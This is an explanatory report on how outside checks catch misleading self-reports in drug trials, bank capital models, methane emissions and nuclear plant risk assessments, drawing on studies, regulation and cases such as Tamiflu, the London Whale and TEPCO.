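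The new review, by Jefferson and colleagues (2014), used study reports instead of journal articles. It found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but increased nausea and vomiting and did not clearly reduce hospital admissions. The FDA had been cautious from the beginning. According to its label, the drug has not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Governments that bought stockpiles could therefore have read a more accurate summary in the FDA label than in the journals.

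Access to the full data clarified the disagreement over the Cochrane conclusion but did not settle it. Dobson and colleagues (2015), with funding originally from Roche, analyzed data on individual patients and found that among those with confirmed flu, 0.6% of patients on the drug were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. The Cochrane team had objected to analyzing confirmed cases separately, partly because doctors often treat patients without knowing whether they have flu.

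### Registration and results laws

The oldest remedy is to register every trial publicly before it starts. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post summary results, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Violations can bring fines of more than $10,000 a day.

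Sponsors often post trial results late or not at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had posted 41% on time and 64% at all. At $10,000 a day, the fine for a trial that is a year late would be $3.65 million, and the 2022 antidepressant follow-up cites a total of more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected. If companies do not expect to pay, the fines give them little reason to report a bad result.

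Registered trials can still produce misleading articles if nobody compares the articles with the registrations. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only 9 had reported their outcomes correctly. They sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the editors published 23. All five journals had endorsed rules against switching outcomes. The FDA has an advantage over journals because it employs people to make these comparisons and can refuse approval if a company won't explain a change.

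The EMA publishes more. Under a 2014 policy, it posts the clinical reports that companies submit, after the companies remove personal details and a limited amount of confidential material. It published the first reports in 2016, suspended most of the work in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and restarted in stages from 2023. The policy has so far covered reports but not patient-level datasets, so readers can check how a company analyzed its data but can't repeat the analysis.

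Researchers who want the datasets themselves mostly apply to controlled platforms such as Vivli or Yale University's YODA Project. They submit a plan, a panel reviews it, and they sign an agreement not to identify patients. They then usually work on the platform's computers, where they can run analyses but can't take the data away. Companies decide which trials to list, so the platforms are a limited check on those that would rather not take part.

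### Rejection letters

When the FDA turns a drug down, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For a long time, the agency normally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a 2026 column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, cites a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements included 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusal, or 14%.

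The FDA began publishing drug rejection letters in bulk in July 2025, and in September it promised to release new ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (Fierce Biotech, 2026) reports that the petition asked the FDA to give companies more say before release and to remove all confidential information. The FDA released 14 more letters in July. By November it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

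The legal basis for publishing these letters is in dispute. FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the page that hosts the database, cites freedom-of-information law and the agency's disclosure rules. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that releasing letters for unapproved drugs breaks those rules, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The FDA planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would give its commissioner clearer power to publish. Until such a rule is in force, there is a fair chance that nobody outside the company and the agency will read an embarrassing letter.

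### Objections to releasing data

Companies' first objection is patient privacy. Removing details that could identify someone, such as age, country and date of diagnosis, can also make the data useless for re-analysis. Controlled-access platforms solve most of this problem, but they slow the work. Privacy is a much weaker objection to releasing study reports and summary results, which need to contain little or no information about individuals. Patients also took risks to produce the evidence, and they gain nothing when companies withhold it.

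Companies also object on grounds of commercial confidence. Results give away less than designs do, but a rival could still learn from a study report how to plan its own trial, and a regulator in a country with weak protections might accept the report in support of a copy. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld the EMA's decision to release a report by the company PTC Therapeutics. Companies can still keep particular passages back, but they have to explain how each one would harm them. The cost of sorting out those passages is a more practical obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has said that he dropped the idea of publishing rejection letters because of the staff time that redaction would take, and not because industry objected. (AI developers and their assessors have the same argument over redaction.)

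The third objection is that outsiders will do bad re-analyses and frighten patients away from good drugs. Someone who tries enough subgroups and outcomes will find an alarming result by chance, and some re-analysts have careers or lawsuits that depend on the result. Ebrahim and colleagues (2014) found 37 published re-analyses of trial data, 13 of which reached a different conclusion from the original article. That doesn't show which conclusions were right, and only 5 of the 37 came from entirely independent teams, so there was little evidence about hostile outsiders.

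The solution is to make re-analysts publish their plan before they see the data, as regulators already require companies to do. Commissioning two separate analyses also helps. When doubts arose about Infuse, a bone-growth product for spinal surgery, its manufacturer Medtronic gave all its trial data to Yale, which commissioned separate analyses from groups in Oregon and York. In 2013 both concluded that Infuse had little meaningful advantage over a bone graft in reducing patients' pain. Because the two groups agreed, their conclusion was much harder to dismiss than a single critical article would have been.

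## Bank risk models: backtesting and shared test portfolios

Supervisors can check a bank's trading model against new results every trading day, whereas the FDA re-analyzes a drug trial after it has ended. Bank supervisors have relied on these daily checks since the late 1990s, and researchers have used records from them to estimate how much risk banks still leave out.

### Why banks calculate their own requirements

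A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum because governments tend to rescue failing banks, and banks that expect a rescue take more risk. Banks generally find capital expensive, so they prefer a low minimum.

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, based the minimum capital for loans on a few broad categories. A loan to a risky company required as much capital as a loan to a safer one but earned more interest, so banks had an incentive to choose the risky company. Banks could use models to match capital to risk. The Basel Committee allowed models for calculating capital against trading losses in 1996, and its next agreement, Basel II, extended their use to loans.

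This gave banks a reason to underestimate their losses. If the requirement is three times the estimated loss, a bank that trims $1 from the estimate saves $3 of capital. This is also hard to spot. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, note that many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters.

Supervisors therefore approve models before banks can use them to set capital. In Germany, which adopted Basel II in 2007, a bank submitted a plan for moving its loans to the new system over at most five years. It had to show that it had already used each model internally for at least three years, and supervisors kept a portfolio on the old system if its model didn't satisfy them. After approval, the bank couldn't move individual loans in or out of the portfolio, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

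### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. One simple method of calculating VaR is to work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and take roughly the fifth-worst result. VaR does not measure how bad the worst days could be.

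The 1996 rules based capital on VaR over ten days, which banks usually calculate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10. A one-day VaR of $10 million becomes about $32 million, and applying the basic multiplier of 3 gives a capital requirement of about $95 million.

Backtesting compares a model's past predictions with actual outcomes. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions, the trading days in the last 250 on which it lost more than its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and sets the multiplier used to calculate its capital requirement.

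The chance of getting exactly k exceptions comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that each day's result is independent of the others:

P(k) = [250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

For an accurate model, the chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these come to 89.2%, so an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days averages five exceptions a year, twice as many as an accurate model. The same calculation, with 0.02 in place of 0.01 and 0.98 in place of 0.99, gives it a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

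| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
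| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

Small differences in coverage matter financially. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model with 98% coverage gives a VaR about 12% too low, and one with 97% coverage gives a VaR about 19% too low. The backtest catches the 19% error in most years but misses the 12% error almost half the time.

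Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. If supervisors challenged every bank with three or more exceptions, they would challenge 46% of accurate models and still pass 12% of those with 98% coverage. More data would help, because over 1,000 days the same method would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a model with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But collecting that data takes four years, by which time the bank will probably have changed both its model and its holdings.

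The Committee admitted that the test has limited power, so it created a yellow zone instead of a single pass mark. A bank in that zone should generally face a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound, for example by showing that markets suddenly became more volatile, which nearly any model would have missed. An error in the calculation is more serious, and the supervisor can withdraw approval for the model. In the red zone, the multiplier is meant to rise automatically.

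The capital penalties are mild. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million. If it reports $80 million, it holds $240 million. Five exceptions would raise that to $272 million and seven to $292 million. The bank would hold more than $300 million only if it reached nine exceptions, which a model with 97% coverage does only about a third of the time. The Committee set the multipliers roughly to make up for the missing capital, so most of the deterrent has to come from extra scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use the model. A bank that understates its risk by a fifth for one quarter and is accurate for the other three has about a two-in-three chance of ending the year in the green zone.

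Supervisors also have to decide what counts as a loss. A bank's actual daily result includes fees and the results of trades made during the day, which the model does not predict. If a bank loses $11 million on its holdings but earns $2 million in fees, its net loss of $9 million is within a VaR of $10 million, even though the loss on its holdings exceeded it. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second test, using the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's holdings unchanged.

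A loss just over the limit also counts the same as one 50 times larger. In 2013 the Committee proposed replacing VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the cut-off. It has since replaced the 1996 document but kept backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* applies backtesting to individual trading desks, which makes it harder for a bank to hide one desk's bad model among several good ones.

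### Whether banks understate trading risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses exceptions to test whether banks under-report risk when capital is scarce. It covers 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed VaR on one day in 100. If exceptions become more common when the bank is short of capital, riskier trading alone can't explain the increase.

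The average was 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But banks overstated their risk in calm years, when the average was 0.09 (2002–2006) and 0.15 (after 2009), and badly understated it in the financial crisis, when the average was 1.52 (2007–2009).

Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and allowed for changes that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. The effect was much larger in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

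Some banks could have had worse models that failed just as they were losing money. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues compared banks near the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception, but its model should be about as good as that of a bank just inside the green zone. Banks heading for the yellow zone had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those on course to stay green. This is weaker evidence than the result on equity, because the yellow group contains only 24 quarterly reports and exceptions tend to cluster when markets are volatile. The overall pattern still fits deliberate under-reporting better than bad luck.

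### Giving every bank the same portfolio

Supervisors can find a model that gives unusually low estimates without waiting for losses, by giving many banks the same hypothetical portfolio and comparing the results. The Basel Committee's first such exercise with trading portfolios included 15 banks. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found that about a quarter of the variation in capital for a diversified portfolio came from the different multipliers that supervisors had imposed. Supervisors usually kept those multipliers secret, so investors comparing two banks' published figures couldn't adjust for them.

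The second exercise used more realistic holdings. Seventeen banks from nine countries ran their models on 35 portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit products, and ten of them also tested seven portfolios of complicated credit products. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that capital requirements for the portfolio combining the 35 ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another for identical holdings. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation was between 24% and 30% of the average.

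One major cause of the variation in VaR was the length of the price history each bank used. After a calm year, a bank that looks back one year will get a lower VaR than one whose data also covers a crisis, and the rules can allow both choices. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same data period and two other shared assumptions, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in how banks calculated the gains and losses on the test portfolios.

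A shared portfolio can reveal an outlier in two weeks, much sooner than a backtest, but it can't show which bank is right. The Committee didn't try to judge which models were correct, and a bank with an unusually high estimate may be the only one to have noticed a risk. Banks that know supervisors will compare them may also start aiming for estimates near the middle of the range. Because banks know which portfolios are tests, good estimates for those portfolios don't guarantee equally careful estimates for their own holdings.

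### The same borrowers at different banks

Using real loans avoids that last problem. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, each of which estimates the company's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to meet its debts within a year. That chance depends on the company, so the banks' estimates should be similar.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014 working paper; revised and published in 2018) compared 15 banks' risk estimates from 2010 to 2013 for 14,870 of these shared loans. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the middle estimate for the same loan, and another's were 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

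The gap was larger for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained their interest rates less well, which suggests that lending staff had information that the reported estimates left out. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates didn't yet determine their required capital, so they had a reason to prepare favorable models but probably less pressure to do so. The comparison doesn't use actual defaults, so it can't show whether low-capital banks were too optimistic or the others too cautious.

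Behn and colleagues had data on defaults for their study of 1,603 German banks, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. Forty-five of the banks adopted models for setting loan capital and moved their loans over in stages. A company could therefore have one loan whose capital requirement depended on the lender's estimate of default risk and another, from a different bank, whose requirement didn't. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. This reduced the requirement for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

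Companies also defaulted more often than the models predicted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The banks charged higher interest on the loans with low official default estimates, so they seem to have known that those loans were risky.

Banks don't seem to have lowered their old estimates. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate barely changed, and the largest errors were in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. A bank can get a low total by choosing borrowers whose risk its model happens to underestimate, even if every employee follows the approved procedure. A supervisor who checks only that staff followed the procedure would miss this.

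The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, inspected their models directly. Between 2016 and 2021, its Targeted Review of Internal Models carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Banks could keep their models but had to fix the problems. The ECB's decisions raised risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate minimum capital, by about €275 billion. At the basic rate of 8%, that means €22 billion more capital. The review took years and a large staff, but inspectors could tell banks what to repair, which neither a backtest nor a shared portfolio can show alone.

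### The London Whale

In January 2012, the JPMorgan office that invested the bank's surplus deposits was over its VaR limit. Its positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, were so large that one of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as "the London Whale". The bank switched to a new model that roughly halved the office's VaR and brought it back under the limit.

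JPMorgan's own model reviewers had approved the change. The bank's investigation found that staff were running the model through spreadsheets and copying in data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change is 40% of the average but 20% of the sum, so the mistake halved the measured volatility.

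In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trading losses eventually reached about $6.2 billion. Backtesting a new model takes months of results, but a supervisor who runs the old and new models on the same holdings can see a sudden drop in VaR immediately. The bank should have to explain the drop before using the new figure.

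### Internal validation and the capital floor

The JPMorgan reviewers were doing a job that US regulators had described the year before in SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. The regulators asked banks to have each model checked by people independent of its developers, with the skill and authority to challenge them. The reviewers were to examine the theory and data behind the model, monitor how staff used it, and compare its predictions with results. Such reviewers work for the bank, but they leave records that a supervisor can inspect.

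US regulators replaced their guidance on model risk management on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the documents they withdrew, along with guidance on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies involved, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance covers simpler kinds of AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

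Separate, binding capital rules require approval and backtesting of trading models, so the change will probably matter most for models that aren't used to set capital requirements, such as those used to decide who gets a loan. A bank that cuts back on checking these models now faces less risk of action from its supervisor.

Regulators have also limited how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Under a floor that the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. Lowering the model estimate further wouldn't reduce its required capital, though lowering it from €90 billion to €80 billion would.

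Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds. The EU's 2024 law started it at 50% in 2025 and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030, and the UK has scheduled its version to begin in 2027. The US has had a stricter floor for loans since a 2010 law. Large banks there have to meet the requirement from the standard formulas even if their models give a lower one. US regulators proposed a broader set of changes to capital rules in March 2026. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III*, a comparison of national rules, describes how international banks have to follow several versions of the same agreement.

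A floor works only if banks can't influence the figures used to calculate it. In the Basel Committee's 2013 exercise, the floor for complicated credit products used the banks' own default estimates, and it varied more from bank to bank than the results of any of the models it was supposed to limit.

### The case for keeping the models

Behn and colleagues think their evidence favors simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Simple rules are easier to enforce, and only the largest banks could afford to adopt the models. These banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard formulas, so the reform helped the institutions whose failure would do the most damage.

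But the same study contains a good argument for keeping models. German banks' estimates for loans still under the standard formulas didn't have the same downward bias. The banks could evidently estimate risk reasonably well, but their estimates got worse when lower numbers saved them money. Supervisors could therefore keep collecting the estimates while reducing how much capital depends on them.

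Models also let supervisors check predictions against outcomes. A rule that gives every corporate loan the same weight doesn't predict which borrowers will default, so supervisors have nothing to backtest. Standard formulas also contain errors, which every bank using them shares. The Basel Committee therefore wants some variety among models, since the financial system could become less stable if all banks measured risk in the same way.

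The floor is a sensible compromise, but it brings back some of the old problem. Once a bank reaches the floor, the standard formulas alone determine how much capital it needs. Where those formulas treat a safe company and a risky one alike, the bank again has a reason to lend to the risky one.

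## Energy: checking company reports against outside measurement

Bank supervisors test a bank's model with figures that come mostly from the bank. Outsiders can check company reports on methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, more independently, because a plane can fly over a gas field and measure the leaks. Nobody can measure the risk of a reactor accident or see oil two miles underground, so checks on claims about either depend much more on the company's own records.

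### How companies calculate methane emissions

Oil and gas companies estimate most of the methane they report rather than measure it. They count their equipment and multiply by a standard emission factor, which is an average release per device from earlier research, often at other companies' sites. For example, 100 gas-powered valve controllers that each vent 0.2 kg of methane an hour in normal use would release about 175 tonnes over the 8,760 hours in a year.

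Now suppose a hatch on one of the company's storage tanks sticks open and releases 100 kg an hour for 73 days before anyone notices. That adds 175 tonnes, which doubles the company's emissions. But the company bases its calculation on its equipment, which hasn't changed, so it honestly reports the same total as before.

A factor could in principle include average emissions from rare failures, but a few sites emit so much that this average is hard to measure. Evan Sherwin, an energy analyst who led one of the largest aerial studies, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that roughly 1% of sites produce about half of the emissions in most cases. If 1,000 sites each leak 2 kg an hour, and ten of them also have a fault that releases another 200 kg an hour, the true average is 4 kg an hour. A researcher who measures 50 random sites has about a 60% chance of missing all ten faults and setting the factor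 at 2 kg, half the true average. If the sample includes one fault, the factor comes out at 6 kg, which is 50% too high. Companies that let researchers onto their sites may also be better run than those that don't.

### What aircraft found

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) used ground-based measurements of whole facilities, which included emissions from any malfunctions that day. It scaled the results up to the whole country and checked them against aircraft observations in areas that produce about 30% of US gas. It estimated methane emissions for 2015 at 13 million tonnes, give or take 2 million, or 2.3% of US gas production.

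That was about 60% more than the EPA's national inventory, its official estimate of US emissions. Alvarez and colleagues thought the inventory was lower probably because its methods miss what escapes when equipment isn't working normally. The inventory relies on the same kind of factors as companies do, so the gap is better evidence of a bad method than of dishonest companies.

Aircraft can cover far more sites. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combines 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that together produce 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of gas. The planes couldn't detect small leaks, so the researchers estimated those with simulations and added them. Emissions were about three times the government's estimates on average.

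Losses varied widely by region, from 0.75% of gas production in a gas-rich region to 9.63% in a fast-growing oil region. Oil regions tend to look worse on this measure because their losses are divided by a smaller amount of gas. Sherwin told Technology Networks that in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the team's estimates were the same as the EPA's or lower. A company there could therefore report accurately using a method that fails badly elsewhere.

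The newest flights show a larger gap. EcoPortal's *Un jet científico sobrevoló 12 cuencas de petróleo y gas* (2026) reports that measurements from a research jet over 12 US oil and gas basins showed about five times the emissions in the EPA's figures. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US advocacy group, had earlier announced that emissions were more than four times the EPA's figures. After subtracting methane from coal mines and other sources, EDF found losses from less than 1% of gas production in some basins to nearly 8% in others. The two announcements may describe the same flights, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

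A good objection to aerial surveys is that planes fly in the daytime, when emissions may be higher. Vaughn and colleagues (2018) studied an Arkansas gas field where workers vented wells to clear out liquid, mostly during working hours. Multiplying a midday hourly rate by 24 would overstate the day's emissions, and the timing explained most of the gap between the aircraft measurements and the inventory there. Timing seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap across six regions, but surveys that fly at only one time of day deserve some suspicion.

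### Matching plumes to company reports

A regional total can't show which company's report is wrong. To find that out, outsiders need to trace single plumes to single sites, and some satellites now make this possible. Two campaign groups, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project, compared public satellite data for the New Mexico part of the Permian Basin with operators' reports to the state. Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026) summarizes the results. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the groups linked 166 very large releases to 121 facilities, and a third of the plumes exceeded 500 kg an hour. Pipelines, compressor stations and processing plants between the wells and the customers accounted for 105 of the releases.

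KSFR's *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas* (2026) notes that operators were required to report the leaks. But the great majority didn't appear in the operators' data.

A satellite measures the emission rate only at the moment it passes overhead. A leak of 500 kg an hour adds half a tonne to the year's total if it lasts an hour and 360 tonnes if it lasts a month. The groups had ground-level evidence of longer-running releases at only six of the 121 facilities. Their work is therefore much better evidence that companies left events off their lists than of how much methane they failed to report.

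Researchers check the satellites too, by releasing a metered amount of gas and asking teams that don't know the amount to estimate it. In one test, published by Sherwin and colleagues in 2023, the teams spotted 71% of the releases, and about three-quarters of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate. A 50% error doesn't matter much to an inspector choosing which site to visit, but it would matter a lot if a company had to pay for each tonne emitted. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports success in a more recent test.

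The same data can be used to check governments. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) describes satellite evidence that some countries miscount their methane emissions, which matters when they have promised to cut them.

### Where the reporting rules stand

In 2024 the EPA strengthened its reporting rules for oil and gas, according to its *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*. Companies had to add large releases that the old emission factors missed, and could use more of their own measurements. An analyst had told a private trade meeting in 2023 that the change would be a "major PR headache", according to Santarsiero (2026) in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times, while another later expected an increase of only about 16%. Either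 increase could happen without any extra gas leaking, so the old and new figures aren't comparable.

Many companies publicly asked the EPA to keep the reporting program while lobbying privately to weaken the new method. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposes to end reporting for most industries and to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. The EPA hasn't made a final decision, but it has postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions, the first year in which the new method fully applied (EPA, 2026). Outsiders therefore won't see the method's effect until at least March 2027.

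The US has also postponed a charge on excess methane (EPA, 2026). The charge would have reached $1,500 a tonne, so a company over the threshold would have owed about $260,000 for the stuck hatch described earlier, but only if it found and reported the leak. Like banks that set their own capital, companies would have saved money by reporting less. That would have made outside measurement more necessary, though the charge would also have given companies a strong reason to fix the leaks they knew about.

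The EU has delayed parts of its 2024 methane regulation. Xinhua's *EU proposes one-year delay to methane import rules* (2026) reports that the European Commission first proposed a one-year delay because of high energy prices and worries about supply. Negotiators then extended it to two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026).

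| Requirement | Earlier date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US: reports on 2025 emissions | October 30, 2026 | March 10, 2027 |
| US: charge on excess methane | 2024 emissions onwards | 2034 emissions onwards |
| EU: monitoring and verification rules for importers | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 |
| EU: reports on methane per unit of energy | August 5, 2028 | August 5, 2030 |

The European Parliament voted 341 to 224 on November 26, 2026, to approve the EU delays, which still needed formal endorsement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). Importers would have until May 2030 to show that contracts made or renewed since August 2024 cover only fuel monitored to an equivalent standard.

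For production inside the EU, the regulation requires much more than equipment counts. Companies must measure individual sources, compare the total with measurements of the whole site, and have an independent verifier check the report. The comparison would reveal the stuck hatch, because the site measurement would be far above the sum of the known sources. Verification is a weaker safeguard if the company chooses and pays the verifier, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed.

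Separate US rules limit emissions themselves and let approved outsiders notify the EPA of very large leaks, which operators must then investigate. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, report that the EPA has proposed weaker standards and is poised to drop penalties for these "super-emitters". President Trump told a Texas rally in October that he was "officially terminating" the methane regulations. The legal process is still under way, and the public can comment on the proposal until December 18, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA extends comment period on oil and gas proposal by two days* (2026). If the changes go through, operators will have less reason to fix the leaks that satellites find.

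### Reviewing a reactor's risk model

A reactor risk model, formally called a probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often a chain of failures will occur by multiplying the frequency of the first failure by the probabilities of the later ones. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 25 years on average, or 0.04 times a year. It then needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep cooling the core, and each generator fails 5% of the time. If the generators fail independently, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. This chain would then damage the core 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

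The estimate depends heavily on whether the generators fail independently. If there's a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.25% and core damage becomes a one-in-2,000-year event. The 2011 tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was such a cause, flooding most of the emergency generators at once.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets operators use these models to justify changes to a plant, such as testing a pump less often. Before the NRC relies on a model, engineers from other plants and consulting firms normally compare it with a standard written by two engineering societies. They read the documents in advance and then typically spend about a week at the site, where they question the people who built the model. They judge how well the model meets each requirement in the standard and record shortcomings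 as findings. The operator must fix the shortcomings or explain to the NRC why they don't affect the change it wants to make. A second independent team can confirm the fixes.

The operator keeps the full model. NRC staff mostly see a description of it and the unresolved findings, though they can ask for more. They can also compare its results with those of their own simpler model for each US plant. A large difference shows them where to investigate but not which model is wrong, as with the test portfolios that supervisors give to banks.

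A regulator would struggle to hire people who know as much about running a reactor as peer reviewers do. But the reviewers work for companies whose own models will need reviewing, so they may be a little too lenient. This is partly why the NRC's access to the findings and its separate models are useful.

### What the review at TEPCO would have missed

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records at its nuclear plants. The investigation covered 29 cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s, many involving cracks in parts inside the reactors. Investigators later learned that staff at Fukushima Daiichi had also cheated in the early 1990s on a leak test of the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. The staff had pumped air into it so that it seemed to leak less. TEPCO's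 chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

A review of TEPCO's risk models probably wouldn't have found any of this, because reviewers check whether a model uses the plant's records properly and generally assume the records are true. If the generators in the earlier example really fail 20% of the time, but false test records put the figure at 5%, both will fail together 4% of the time. The frequency of core damage would then be 0.0016 a year, or about once in 625 years instead of once in 10,000, even though every step of the operator's calculation was correct.

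Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for the US manufacturer General Electric, revealed the false records when he wrote to the Japanese government in 2000 about a cracked steam dryer and an edited inspection video. The regulator took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime it gave TEPCO information that identified him. Auditors who want to catch false records need to inspect the equipment themselves and talk to the people who do the work. Those people need to know that the regulator won't pass on their names.

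### Confidential reviews by other operators

US nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, watching crews work, interviewing staff and inspecting equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

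INPO can't shut a plant or fine its owner, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Chief executives also learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that they care about one another's ratings because an accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

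INPO's reports are confidential. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for copies, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. The judges reasoned that INPO had shared the reports voluntarily and wouldn't normally publish them, so releasing them could make the industry less willing to share future reports.

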